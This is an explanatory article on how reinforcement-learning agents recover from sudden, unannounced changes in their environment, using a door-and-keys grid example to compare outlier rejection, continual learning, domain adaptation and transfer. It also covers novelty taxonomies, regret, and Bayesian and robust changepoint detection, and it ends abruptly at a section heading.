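# Adapting to Sudden Environment Change: How It Differs from Outlier Rejection, Continual Learning and Transfer, and How to Test Each

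## Five problems that begin with unexpected data

Adaptation to sudden environment change is the ability of an artificial agent to recover, without being told of the change, when the environment it learned to act in starts to work differently. Much of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. Methods in that field mostly assume that an agent will work under the same rules it trained under. Real settings often break this assumption, as when roadworks close the usual route or a software update moves a folder. Four related problems also begin with data the agent did not expect: outlier rejection, continual learning, domain adaptation and transfer learning. The five problems share many methods but require different behaviour, and a habit that helps an agent with one can make it fail at another.

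### The door and its two keys

One small example can illustrate all five problems. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a test environment built on MiniGrid, an existing toolkit of simple grid worlds. In its opening illustration, an agent has to reach a green goal square on the far side of a locked door. The grid contains a yellow key and a blue key, and only the yellow key opens the door. After enough attempts, the agent learns to fetch the yellow key, open the door and walk to the goal. Then, at a moment the agent cannot foresee, the yellow key stops working and the blue key starts working.

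The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, which extends the NovGrid work, Balloch (2024) writes it as M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩. S is the set of states, and a state here records where the agent and the keys are, which key the agent carries and whether the door is open. A is the set of actions, such as turning, stepping forward, picking up a key and trying the door. P is the transition function, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, which in the grid gives a reward when the agent reaches the green square. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and reinforcement learning aims to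 find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The theory usually also assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that P and R never change. The key swap violates this assumption only slightly. Before the swap, the yellow key opens the door with probability 1 and the blue key opens it with probability 0. After the swap, these probabilities are reversed. The rest of P and all of R stay the same.

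In a fixed MDP, a good policy needs only the current state. Even this small swap undermines that guarantee, because the grid looks the same as before and doesn't show which key now works. The agent can only find out by trying. Then either it remembers that the yellow key failed and acts on that memory, or further training changes its policy. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys the first approach, in which a trained model keeps its parameters fixed and adapts only through the record of past events it receives as input.

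### What makes a change sudden

A sudden change is a lasting, unannounced shift from one MDP, M, to a related one, M′. Balloch and colleagues, like much of the literature, call it a "novelty". The key swap is what they call a delta change, because the best solution stays the same length. Barrier changes make it longer, and shortcut changes make it shorter. Balloch's thesis adds that a novelty must be "previously unseen", so if the door alternated between yellow and blue every week, the second blue week would no longer qualify.

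Balloch and colleagues also ran the swap, on a 6×6 grid. They trained an agent with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500,000 steps, or a little under 2,000 episodes (attempts from start to finish). Then they exchanged the keys, and the agent's reward dropped steeply. The agent had no special mechanism for handling change and just kept learning. It took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before. They present this as a baseline for later agents to beat, and one demonstration with one algorithm can't be much more than that. Still, 300,000 steps is a lot for learning one fact about one lock when nearly everything else the agent knew was still true.

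An early statement of the general problem came from Pat Langley of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, which the AAAI conference published in 2020, named the problem open-world learning and laid it out like an exercise. Three things are given:

- an agent architecture that uses expertise to operate in a range of environments;
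- expertise that is good enough for acceptable performance there;
- limited experience with an environment in which "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance".

The agent then has to find when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will make its performance acceptable again. In the door example, it has to identify the episode when the yellow key stopped working and the new rule about the blue key.

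Langley assumed that the changes are reasonably stable, so long-term learning is worthwhile, and that they affect only some aspects of the environment, so starting from scratch would waste most of what the agent knows. He also required the agent to repair its knowledge faster than the environment changes. He therefore thought ordinary reinforcement learning impractical for physical agents without a simulator, because it needs too many runs. A grid world can supply 300,000 steps quickly, but an underwater vehicle that meets an unfamiliar current, one of his examples, can't gather data that fast. He proposed instead an agent with four parts: one performs the task, one monitors for mismatches between expectation and observation, one diagnoses their cause, and one repairs the faulty piece of knowledge.

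Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, credited the introduction of this class of problems to SAIL-ON, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, which also helped fund NovGrid. He complained that the phrase "open-world" had led some researchers to think the problem must be entirely unconstrained. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, sorts uses of this ambiguous phrase into partially and fully open worlds. Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024), distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They largely agree with Langley that the system has to detect an unexpected change, characterize it and adapt.

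The same problem now comes up for agents built on large language models. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They keep the instruction and the test of success fixed but make an undisclosed change that breaks an assumption behind a strategy that used to work. For instance, an agent may assume it can write files to a certain folder, then find the folder read-only. The expectation can come from what the model has learned about computers in general rather than from practice in that environment, so the change is between two versions of a task, not between two moments in one run.

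### The same door in five versions

Suppose the lock jams. The agent tries the yellow key and nothing happens, but on the next try the door opens as usual. The failed attempt is an outlier, an observation that departs from the expected distribution while the process behind the data stays the same. Perhaps this lock has always jammed on one try in a hundred, in which case the true P contains a 0.99 where the agent had assumed a 1. An agent that threw out its knowledge of keys because of the jam would be worse off. Balloch and colleagues describe outlier methods as assuming a correct distribution and treating whatever falls outside it as aberrant. After a sudden change, that distribution is itself wrong, but the agent can't tell from the first failed try whether it has met an outlier or a change.

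If the yellow key goes on failing, the environment has undergone a sudden change. The few surprising failures now describe the world, and the long record of the key's successes is misleading. But what the agent knows about walls, picking things up and the way to the goal still holds. Run and Ding's survey centres on which parts of an agent's accumulated experience still describe the world it is acting in. They point out that old evidence can be valid or stale, and that stale evidence can become useful again if an earlier regime returns.

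If the building instead has some doors that take the yellow key and some that take the blue, and the agent learns about them one after the other, the problem is continual learning. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this as continuing to acquire knowledge while retaining what was learned before. For Balloch and colleagues, the clearest difference from adapting to a sudden change is the scoring. A continual learner trains on one task at a time but is tested on that task and all earlier ones, whereas after a sudden change only performance in the changed world counts. An agent that overwrites "yellow" with "blue" therefore gets full marks after the swap but fails at every yellow door in the building with both kinds. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on new data. If the two kinds of door look alike, no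 agent can know at sight which key to fetch, so the continual test, unlike the swap, has to supply a cue or leave time for a second try.

In the next version, painters have changed the colour of the walls overnight, but the yellow key still opens the door. An agent that acts on raw pixels may fail anyway, because the patterns it learned to respond to have gone. Domain adaptation means making a model that learned on one distribution of inputs work on another, with the task unchanged. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) defines it for reinforcement learning by comparing a source MDP with a target MDP: the states may differ a great deal, the actions are the same, and the transitions and rewards are structurally similar. In the paper's example, an agent learns to pick up oranges in blue rooms and to avoid apples in red ones. If it has learned "orange in a blue room" as a single concept,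 it will not know what to do with oranges in red rooms. The paper judges a policy by how little its performance drops in the target domain without further training.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls the two sides of this contrast virtual drift and real drift. In virtual drift, the observations change but the best action in the same circumstances does not. In real drift, the same observation comes to require a different action. New paint on the walls is virtual drift, and the key swap is real drift. The distinction is not always clear, because it depends on what counts as the state. If the keys lie in random places and the painters also exchange the keys' colours, the agent sees a blue key that opens the door and a yellow key that doesn't, exactly what it would see if someone had changed the lock.

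Finally, the agent moves to a different building, with other rooms, doors and keys, and gets time to practise there before anyone scores it. This is the usual form of transfer learning, in which an agent uses what it learned on a source task to learn or perform a target task better. Balloch and colleagues call transfer learning the closest analogue of their problem and name two differences. The target in transfer learning can be anything from part of the old task to something unrelated, whereas the environments before and after a sudden change are always related by some transformation, usually a realistic one. The agent in the changed environment also has to adapt efficiently while it is already at work. Langley instead lists transfer as the case in which the agent knows that a change has happened. In his thesis, Balloch writes that in most transfer problems the designer knows the target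 in advance, has a period for fine-tuning, or both. In online test-time adaptation the designer has neither, and the agent's score counts from its first step in the new environment.

| Problem and version of the door | Has the process changed? | Keep or discard the surprising data? | Is the change announced? | Does the old task still count? | Practice before scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier: the lock jams once | No | Discard, or treat as ordinary noise | There is no change to announce | Yes, it is the only task | Not applicable |
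| Sudden change: the blue key replaces the yellow | Yes, lastingly | Keep, and drop the old data that it contradicts | No | No | No |
| Continual learning: both kinds of door | Yes, from one task to the next | Keep, and preserve the old skills too | Usually | Yes, along with every other earlier task | Yes, on each task in turn |
| Domain adaptation: the repainted room | In appearance only | Keep, to correct perception and not the rule about keys | It varies | Usually not | None in zero-shot work, otherwise some |
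| Transfer: a different building | Yes, perhaps greatly | Keep, as training data | Usually | Usually not | Usually |

Each "usually" describes common practice in the field, not part of a definition. Balloch and colleagues acknowledge that continual learning tasks can overlap and need not have clear boundaries, and that some transfer work is zero-shot, with no practice.

An agent that never reuses a key once it has failed shows how much the differences between these problems matter. After the swap, this agent is close to ideal, since it wastes only one attempt. When the lock merely jams, it gives up the only key that works and never gets through the door again. In the building with both kinds of door, its first blue door ends its success with yellow ones. In the repainted room, the rule doesn't help an agent that can no longer recognise a key. In the different building, the rule's effect on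 the score depends on how the practice period goes, because scoring comes later. An agent that instead tries the yellow key twenty times before it looks at the blue one gets through every jam but wastes twenty attempts after every swap.

### What NovGrid holds fixed

Balloch and colleagues treat everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including the agent's body and sensors. A weakened gripper therefore counts as a change in the environment, just as a changed lock does. They make two restrictions within this scope.

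The agent's goal stays the same after the change, and so does the reward for achieving it. They acknowledge that goals change in the real world, but they consider such changes closely related to continual and multitask learning and leave the combination to future work. Singh and colleagues also exclude goal changes for terminal agents, whereas Langley's catalogue of possible changes includes changes to agents' goals and values.

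The other restriction is that the number of actions and the size and shape of the observations stay constant. What an action does may change, and the agent may face new situations, but it never gains an extra control or a second camera. The same network can therefore run before and after the change, which rules out rebuilding the agent mid-experiment as a cause of any drop in its score. The restriction also means that NovGrid doesn't cover agents that receive a new tool.

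A third, looser condition is that the old and new environments must be related. Balloch and colleagues set no limit on how different the two can be, and they list a measure of that difference as future work. In the example of the two keys, the environments are clearly related. But if a robot goes from a warehouse to a forest, one researcher could call it a sudden change and another could call it transfer, and the definition gives no way to decide between them.

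Researchers also don't agree that the five problems are separate. Balloch and colleagues count domain adaptation as one part of adaptation to novelty, so an unannounced coat of paint would fall under both. Balloch's thesis treats adaptation to novelty as a form of transfer learning, and Higgins and colleagues describe domain adaptation as a form of transfer too. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes research on changing environments from continual learning by emphasis. Research on changing environments starts from assumptions about how the environment changes, while continual learning starts from the learning algorithm, which may have to keep adapting even if the environment never changes. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) concerns a robot that has to do well after an abrupt switch from one MDP to another.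 This is the problem of the two keys under the name of continual learning, except that the robot's rewards may change too.

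## Specifying what changed and whether it matters

The names of these fields overlap, so a reader can't tell from a field's name what happened to the environment. A useful description has to cover both how the environment changed and how much worse an agent does if it keeps behaving as before, which the word "novelty" conflates.

### NovGrid's three dimensions

Balloch and colleagues first classify changes by whether they affect objects or actions. Objects are the parts of the environment that the agent doesn't control, such as keys, doors and lava. For example, a door that used to be unlocked might now be locked. Actions are the agent's means of affecting the world, and an action changes when its preconditions or effects do. For example, the agent might now have to give the pick-up command twice before it holds the key.

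Their second dimension separates a property of one thing ("unary") from a relation between things ("non-unary"). Whether the door is locked is a unary property. The key swap is non-unary because it changes which key opens the door.

The third dimension is how the change affects the best solution. A door that suddenly needs two keys is a barrier change, the key swap is a delta change, and lava that stops being deadly is a shortcut change, since the agent may now cross it and avoid the door.

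The three dimensions give twelve combinations. NovGrid has eleven ready-made changes that cover all twelve, because toggling a door's lock creates a barrier when it locks the door and a shortcut when it unlocks it.

| | Barrier | Delta | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, one thing | An unlocked door becomes locked | The goal moves | A locked door becomes unlocked |
| Object, relation | The door needs two keys, not one | The blue key replaces the yellow | Lava becomes harmless |
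| Action, one thing | Picking up takes two commands | The agent can handle only blue things, where before it could handle only yellow | The agent can pick things up from two squares away |
| Action, relation | Actions sometimes fail to occur as chosen | Carrying an object changes how the agent moves | One forward command covers two squares |

Some of these placements are debatable. Balloch and colleagues describe the longer reach as a change to a relational precondition, yet they list it among the properties of one thing. The key swap could also count as an action change, since the precondition for opening the door is now holding a blue key. Whether the swap is a delta change depends on the layout. If the blue key is in a far corner, the best route becomes longer, so the swap is a barrier change in that grid. The delta label holds only on average over grids with randomly placed keys.

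The dimensions also don't cover whether a change affects one door or every door, a distinction Balloch and colleagues leave to future work. An agent that has just found one altered lock would need to know this before it reaches the next lock.

The third dimension is probably the most useful in practice, because it predicts which changes the agent will notice. After a barrier or delta change, the old routine usually fails, which alerts the agent. After a shortcut change, the old routine may still work. An agent that has stopped exploring can keep fetching a key for a door that no longer needs one, without any drop in reward.

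### The world, the observations and the agent

NovGrid's dimensions describe a change from the designer's point of view, but the agent has only its observations, so it can miss a change or detect one that didn't happen. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021; a shorter version of a 2020 preprint) therefore separates three spaces. The world space contains the full state w, including which key the lock accepts. A perceptual operator P, which covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent, maps w to an observation x = P(w) in the observation space. In the door example, x is a picture of the grid that doesn't show which key the lock accepts. The agent space contains the agent's internal states. A recognition function takes x and the current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action.

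In the first two spaces, novelty depends on a dissimilarity measure D and a threshold δ. Let E be all the world states the agent has been through so far, whether or not it remembers them. A new state w′ is a world novelty if

min D_w(w, w′) > δ_w, taken over all w in E.

In words, even the most similar earlier state differs from w′ by more than the threshold. Observation novelty is defined the same way, using D_o and δ_o, but the comparison covers only what the agent could perceive. The agent space has no dissimilarity measure, so an observation is an agent novelty if the recognition function can't match it to any internal state or maps it to a state reserved for new things. This third test depends on the agent's own judgment, which may be wrong.

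Users of the framework must choose D and δ to suit the task, and Boult and colleagues accept that each choice yields a different theory of novelty. In *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025) later merged the three spaces into one general space, where users can again set a measure to ignore irrelevant changes.

A poor choice can keep a system from working. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) discusses an underwater vehicle whose simulator treated any change in perception as a meaningful change in the world. In the open sea, such a system keeps reporting discrepancies and can get stuck replanning while the vehicle drifts off course. The vehicle worked in open water only after its developers simplified the perceptual data.

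Combining the three tests gives names to the ways an agent and its world can disagree:

- Just after the key swap, before the agent has tried the yellow key, the change is *imperceptible*. The world is new, but the observations are not.
- Once the yellow key has failed, the observations are new too. If the agent still registers nothing and goes back for the yellow key, the change is *ignored*. If it registers the change, the novelty is *unanimous*.
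- If a transmission glitch makes the yellow key look green for a moment, the novelty is *faux*. The observation is new, but the world is as it was.

An agent whose camera is permanently damaged has to adapt, but this framework and NovGrid classify the change differently. Boult and colleagues treat the camera as part of the perceptual operator, so if nothing else has changed, the novelty is faux. Balloch and colleagues count sensors as part of the environment, so by their definition the environment has changed.

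### What regret adds

Dissimilarity measures how different things are, while regret measures how much the difference hurts the agent's performance. Boult and colleagues define regret as the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best possible action. They tried both measures on CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

To measure dissimilarity, they start the old and new worlds from the same observed state, apply the same action to both and compare the next observed states. The action is the one an optimal agent for the old world would choose. In effect, the measure is that agent's prediction error in the new world.

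Their test agent simulates a push in each direction and takes the better one, and it never corrects its simulation. When they changed gravity or push strength within reasonable limits, the simulation was wrong but the agent balanced the pole as well as before. When they added a sideways force, the agent performed worse, and its performance kept falling as the force grew. Unlike a moderate change in gravity, a sideways force changes which push is right. Both kinds of change caused prediction errors, so only regret distinguished the harmful kind from the harmless one.

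The same dissimilarity measure misses shortcuts. Suppose the door no longer needs a key but looks the same. The optimal agent for the old world still brings the yellow key and the door still opens, so the measured dissimilarity is zero. But the regret is positive if the loss counts wasted steps. A tester who relied on that agent's prediction errors would conclude that nothing had changed.

### Two meanings of "nuisance novelty"

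Boult and colleagues distinguish world regret, which only an oracle with the full facts can compute, from observation regret, which measures the action against what the agent could observe. They call a change a nuisance novelty when the two regrets "significantly disagree".

By this definition, the key swap is a nuisance at first. An oracle would send the agent straight to the blue key, so the first walk to the yellow key incurs world regret. It incurs no observation regret, because no agent could have known better from its observations. Once the yellow key has failed often enough to rule out a jam, fetching it again incurs both kinds of regret, and the swap is no longer a nuisance.

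Balloch credits the term "nuisance novelties" to Boult and colleagues but defines them as novelties that "do not affect the optimal solution". In his notation, the domain (states, actions and transitions) changes while the task (the reward and the set of optimal solutions) stays the same. For example, a second door that the agent never needs might start to require a red key. He warns that such changes can disrupt methods that look for any change without assessing its impact.

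These definitions classify the two doors in opposite ways. Under Balloch's definition, the key swap is never a nuisance, because the best solution now uses a different key, but the second door is. If the agent carries on undisturbed by the second door, Boult and colleagues would call it a *managed* novelty, meaning one with minimal regret.

*Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) suggests how the meaning of "nuisance novelty" may have drifted. It cites the definition based on disagreement, then applies the term to irrelevant changes that a system should tolerate. In its example, someone dances in a shirt of an unfamiliar colour and the system reports a new activity. Both meanings fit here, because the change should do little real harm but the system's regret is high. The two meanings don't always both fit, so anyone reading results on "nuisance novelties" has to check which kind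 the test contained.

### The eight levels of SAIL-ON

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme scored agents on detecting and adapting to hidden changes. One of its working groups sorted changes into levels by the part of the world they affect. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of each level in a research version of Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot at pigs.

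| Level | What is new | Example from NovPhy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things without a will of their own | A pig or block in a new colour |
| 2. Agents | Other entities that act with a purpose | A fan that blows objects off course |
| 3. Actions | The behaviour of those other agents | An air current, treated as an agent, pushes up harder |
| 4. Relations | Static relationships between entities | The slingshot stands on the right, not the left |
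| 5. Interactions | Dynamic behaviour that affects several entities | Round wooden objects become magnetic |
| 6. Rules, or environments | Constraints on everything | Gravity reverses |
| 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | The air current now pushes down |
| 8. Events | Series of changes that no agent's action directly causes | A storm begins when the first bird dies |

The numbering follows Doctor and colleagues, who call level 6 "rules". Gamage and colleagues call it "environments" and reverse levels 4 and 5.

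"Actions" here are those of other agents, whereas NovGrid's action changes affect what the agent itself can do. A weakened gripper has no obvious place among the eight levels. The key swap looks like a change of relation at level 4, or a change of rule at level 6 if it affects every lock, but Gamage and colleagues place NovGrid's changes in the first two levels.

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) acknowledges that some changes fit more than one level. The same problem arises in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which concerns Monopoly, where it is hard to say whether a loaded die is a new class of object. Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, tried to settle such cases with formal tests for all eight categories, though they expect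 some practitioners to disagree with their definitions. The hierarchy is best used as a checklist for building a varied set of tests. It doesn't rank changes by difficulty, so the SAIL-ON teams had to add separate labels of easy, medium and hard.

### Why the agent's strategy matters

Suppose a grid has two routes to the goal, one through the door and one across a strip of harmless lava, and the lava then becomes deadly. An agent that learned to cross the lava fails at once, while one that learned to use the door scores the same as before and may never detect the change. The description of the change is the same for both agents, but it would be wrong to report the second agent's steady score as successful adaptation, because the change did not affect its route.

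Boult and colleagues define novelty relative to the agent, by comparing a new state with everything the agent has experienced. Molineaux and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to compare agents fairly, because two agents can face the same novelty only if their histories are identical. They instead define a change as the difference between two environments, regardless of which agent is in them. An R-transformation alters how the environment works, as the key swap does. A T-transformation alters the process that generates scenarios, for instance by changing where the goal tends to be.

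A tester needs both descriptions. Specifying the difference between environments lets the tester give every agent the same change, but the tester also needs to know each agent's strategy to tell whether that change tested anything.

Gamage and colleagues build this condition into their tasks. They require that the change affect every possible solution, and that the path to a solution differ from the one that worked before. In their example, a bowling lane becomes slippery, and every throw has to cross it. This makes detection trivial, because the agent only has to notice that its old solution has stopped working. A fair test of detection would also need trials in which the old solution still works. In their work on terminal agents, Singh and colleagues instead derive each change from an agent's own successful runs.

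### Measuring size and difficulty

The labels "barrier" and "shortcut" describe the direction in which the best solution moves, but not how far. Balloch and colleagues proposed measuring how far it moves with distances between probability distributions. Such a distance might not predict how hard a change is to adapt to, though, because the NovGrid baseline recovered slowly even from a small change like the key swap.

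In *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, Alspector (2021) instead treats difficulty as the amount of editing that the agent's skill programs need. He approximates this by comparing the programs' information content before and after the change. An agent with a written rule to fetch the yellow key would have to edit one word. The neural network in the NovGrid baseline has no such word, so the same change can be small for one design and large for another. Alspector offers only notional examples.

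Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, tested a measure of how hard it is to react to a change. They compared the sets of action sequences that solve a task before and after the change, which they estimated by letting 50 random agents play for 100 episodes. The measure rises when solutions disappear and when the remaining ones move further from their nearest old counterparts. It falls below zero when the change adds enough solutions. They called a change easy at zero or below, medium up to 0.3 and hard above that. They then ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 Angry Birds levels for each of 12 changes.

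The agents passed 39.5% of levels with easy changes, 38.7% with medium ones and 22.1% with hard ones, so only the hard group was clearly different. Nikonova and colleagues acknowledge two misclassified changes, but their figures for individual changes seem to fit the categories less well than that suggests. One "hard" change lowered the pass rate by 10%, while one "easy" change lowered it by 13% and two "medium" ones by 17% and 19%. With 12 changes in one game, these results are evidence of little more than the measure's ability to identify some very hard cases.

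The method also depends on random agents finding solutions by chance. They sometimes do in Angry Birds, where a level takes only a few shots. But Balloch and colleagues found that a random agent never earned any reward on NovGrid's key-swap grid. Fifty such agents would probably find no solutions before or after the swap, so the method would have nothing to compare.

Difficulty of detection needs to be measured separately. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a measure for Angry Birds that doesn't depend on any particular agent, and checks it against human players. The two kinds of difficulty can differ sharply. For example, if a door stops needing a key, there are more solutions, which moves the change towards "easy" on the scale of Nikonova and colleagues, but an agent that always brings the key gets no sign that anything has changed.

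## Deciding whether a surprise is an outlier or a change

One failure of the yellow key looks the same whether the lock has jammed or someone has changed it. The agent should discount the failure if the lock jammed, but discount its long record of successes if the lock was changed. To decide which happened, it has to consider how often the old lock jams and how often locks change, and it usually has to try the key again.

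### The jammed lock, attempt by attempt

Suppose the lock has a 0.01 chance of changing permanently before each attempt. After a change, the yellow key fails with probability 0.98, since a loose lock occasionally turns anyway. Before a change, the key fails only when the lock jams, which happens with probability j. Let p be the probability that the lock has already changed, given everything observed so far.

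The agent updates p in two steps. Just before an attempt, it allows for a change since the last one:

q = p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

If the key then fails, Bayes' rule gives the new value of p:

p = 0.98q / (0.98q + j(1 − q))

After many successes, p is almost zero, so q is about 0.01. If the old lock jams 2% of the time, the first failure raises p to 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0198) = 0.33, so a jam is still the more likely explanation. Before the second attempt, q is 0.34, and a second failure raises p to 0.96. If the second attempt succeeds instead, p drops to 0.01.

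| Failures in a row | Lock jams 2% of the time | Lock jams 20% of the time | Jams start 2% of the time, then tend to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 4 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

Each failure multiplies the odds of a change by 0.98/j, where j is the lock's jam rate. That factor is 49 for the lock that jams 2% of the time but only 4.9 for the one that jams 20% of the time, so the second lock needs five failures before the probability of a change passes 0.95. An agent that wrongly assumes its lock jams once in 10,000 attempts will be 99% sure of a change after a single failure.

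Which key to try next depends on how many steps each option takes, as well as on the probability of 0.33. Trying the yellow key again takes one step and fetching the blue key takes many, so a second try is sensible. The agent can also test the other explanation, which a passive observer of data can't do. If the blue key opens the door, a jam alone can't explain what the agent has seen.

The calculation is wrong when jams come in runs. The formula treats each jam as independent of the last, so two in a row from the first lock should be very rare. If grit gets into the lock, a jam might still start on 2% of the attempts that follow a success, but after a jam, the next attempt might jam with probability 0.8. A second failure would then be almost as likely with the old lock as with a changed one, so it would multiply the odds of a change by about 1.2 instead of 49. The last column of the table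 shows the correct probability of a change for this lock, which passes 0.95 only after 18 failures. An agent that kept using the original formula would be 96% sure of a change after two failures, and four out of five jams that follow a success would lead to this false alarm.

### Tracking the time since the last change

The agent in this calculation knows in advance how a changed lock behaves. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presents a method that does not need that knowledge. One of the paper's motivating examples is a robot that must navigate when a door may have closed since its last visit.

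Their method tracks the run length, which is the time since the last changepoint. The agent never knows the run length for certain, so it keeps a probability for every possible value. For each new attempt at the door, it would do the following:

1. Allow each run to end with probability H, the hazard, and to continue with probability 1 − H. If changes come on average every 100 attempts, with no tendency to come sooner or later, H is always 0.01.
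2. Predict the outcome separately for each possible run, using only the data from that run. A run that has just begun has no data, so its prediction comes from a prior, a general expectation about locks.
3. Multiply the probability of each run by the probability it gave to what actually happened, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
4. Add the outcome to the record of every run that includes it.

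For example, suppose the agent is sure that the current run consists of 100 successes, and that before seeing any data it considers all failure rates equally likely. The predicted chance of failure after k failures in n attempts is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1/102 for the old run and 1/2 for a new one. After a failure, the old run gets a weight of 0.99 × 1/102, or 0.0097, and the new run gets 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. The probability of a change is therefore 0.34. A second failure raises it to 0.95. These are almost the same answers as before, although the agent had to estimate both failure rates. Having to estimate them makes more difference when the lock is unreliable. If 20 of the 100 attempts had failed, the agent would need seven more failures to pass 0.95, rather than five.

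The agent can average the predictions of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities, without ever declaring a change. This way, it discounts the past only as far as the evidence justifies. After one failure in this example, it would expect the yellow key to fail next time with probability 0.24, between the old run's 0.02 and the new run's 0.67.

Adams and MacKay assume that the data before and after a changepoint have unrelated parameters. This suits a new lock but poorly describes a jam that clears, after which the lock behaves exactly as it did before. They tested the method on share returns, mining disasters and 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. The well data contain many outliers, but most researchers, including Adams and MacKay, have used a version with the outliers already removed, which an agent at work would not have.

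### Limiting the influence of extreme observations

Failures at the door are all alike, but many observations are measurements, which can be wrong by any amount. Robust estimation is the branch of statistics that studies how to keep a few bad measurements from distorting a result.

Suppose the agent records how many steps it takes to reach the goal, and five episodes take 20, 21, 19, 20 and 120 steps. The average is 40, which describes none of them. The average is the value θ that minimises the sum of squared errors, (y − θ)², and squaring gives the distant observation enormous weight. The Huber loss squares small errors but lets large ones grow only in a straight line:

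- (y − θ)² if the error is smaller than a threshold K;
- 2K|y − θ| − K² otherwise.

With K set at 3 steps, the Huber estimate is 20.75. If the fifth episode had taken 1,020 steps, the average would have been 220, but the Huber estimate would still be 20.75. An observation more than K steps from the estimate has the same influence on it however far away it is.

This resistance is harmful after a lasting change. Suppose 100 episodes take 20 steps each, then a collapsed corridor forces a detour and the next 50 take 120 steps each. The Huber estimate over all 150 episodes is 21.5. It stays below 23 as long as the old episodes outnumber the new ones, so the agent would keep predicting a short walk for another 50 episodes. A robust estimate relies on most of the data describing current conditions, which isn't the case just after a change.

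### Finding changepoints among outliers

*Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) uses a robust loss in a method that can also divide the data into segments. Each segment has its own θ, and each additional segment adds a fixed penalty β to the total loss. The best segmentation minimizes this penalized total.

With squared error, the method creates false changepoints to accommodate outliers. The Huber loss might seem the obvious remedy, but Fearnhead and Rigaill proved that it fails too. The method can always put an outlier in a segment of its own, which adds two changepoints and so costs 2β. In return, it no longer has to pay the loss on that outlier. Under the Huber loss, that saving keeps growing as the outlier gets more extreme, so it eventually exceeds 2β. Only a loss with an upper limit prevents this. They therefore recommend the biweight loss,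 which equals the squared error up to K and stays at K² beyond it. (Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, cite the paper for its use of the Huber loss, which is the option it advises against for extreme outliers.)

The limit also imposes a minimum length on segments. In the step counts, K is 3, so an episode treated as an outlier adds at most 9 to the total loss. Suppose the penalty for a new segment, β, is 30. Three long episodes in a row add 27 as outliers, which is less than the penalty, so the method doesn't report a change. Four would add 36, so it does. In general, a segment must contain more than β/K² observations.

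This decision isn't final. If the long episodes stop after the fourth, explaining them as a segment takes two changepoints at a cost of 60, and the method goes back to treating them as outliers. A run needs at least seven long episodes to survive as a segment once things have returned to normal. The method can revise its answer in this way because it updates the best segmentation after every observation:

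Q_t(θ) = min{Q_{t−1}(θ), Q_{t−1} + β} + loss(y_t, θ)

Here Q_t(θ) is the lowest cost of the data so far if the current segment has the value θ, and Q_{t−1} is the lowest cost at the previous step over all values of θ. Taking the minimum decides whether the current segment continues or a new one starts.

On the well data with the outliers left in, the method found all the obvious changes and didn't report one at any cluster of outliers. But when Fearnhead and Rigaill fed in the data one measurement at a time, it took 21 to 27 measurements to detect each change except the last and faintest, which took 40. Most of this delay comes from their settings. They set K to twice the standard deviation of the noise and β to 70 times its variance, so no segment could be shorter than 18 measurements. Raising K would shorten the delay but make the method mistake more outliers for changes. *Fast Online Changepoint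 Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) applies the same cap to a fast detector based on CUSUM, a running total of deviations from the expected value.

The well data also show that whether a reading counts as an outlier depends partly on what the data are for. Fearnhead and Rigaill attribute the extreme readings to a malfunctioning probe. Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, attribute them to short events in geological history, such as floods and volcanic eruptions. If the second explanation is right, the readings record real but thin layers of rock, and they count as outliers only because a driller has no use for layers that thin.

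### Making the Bayesian method robust

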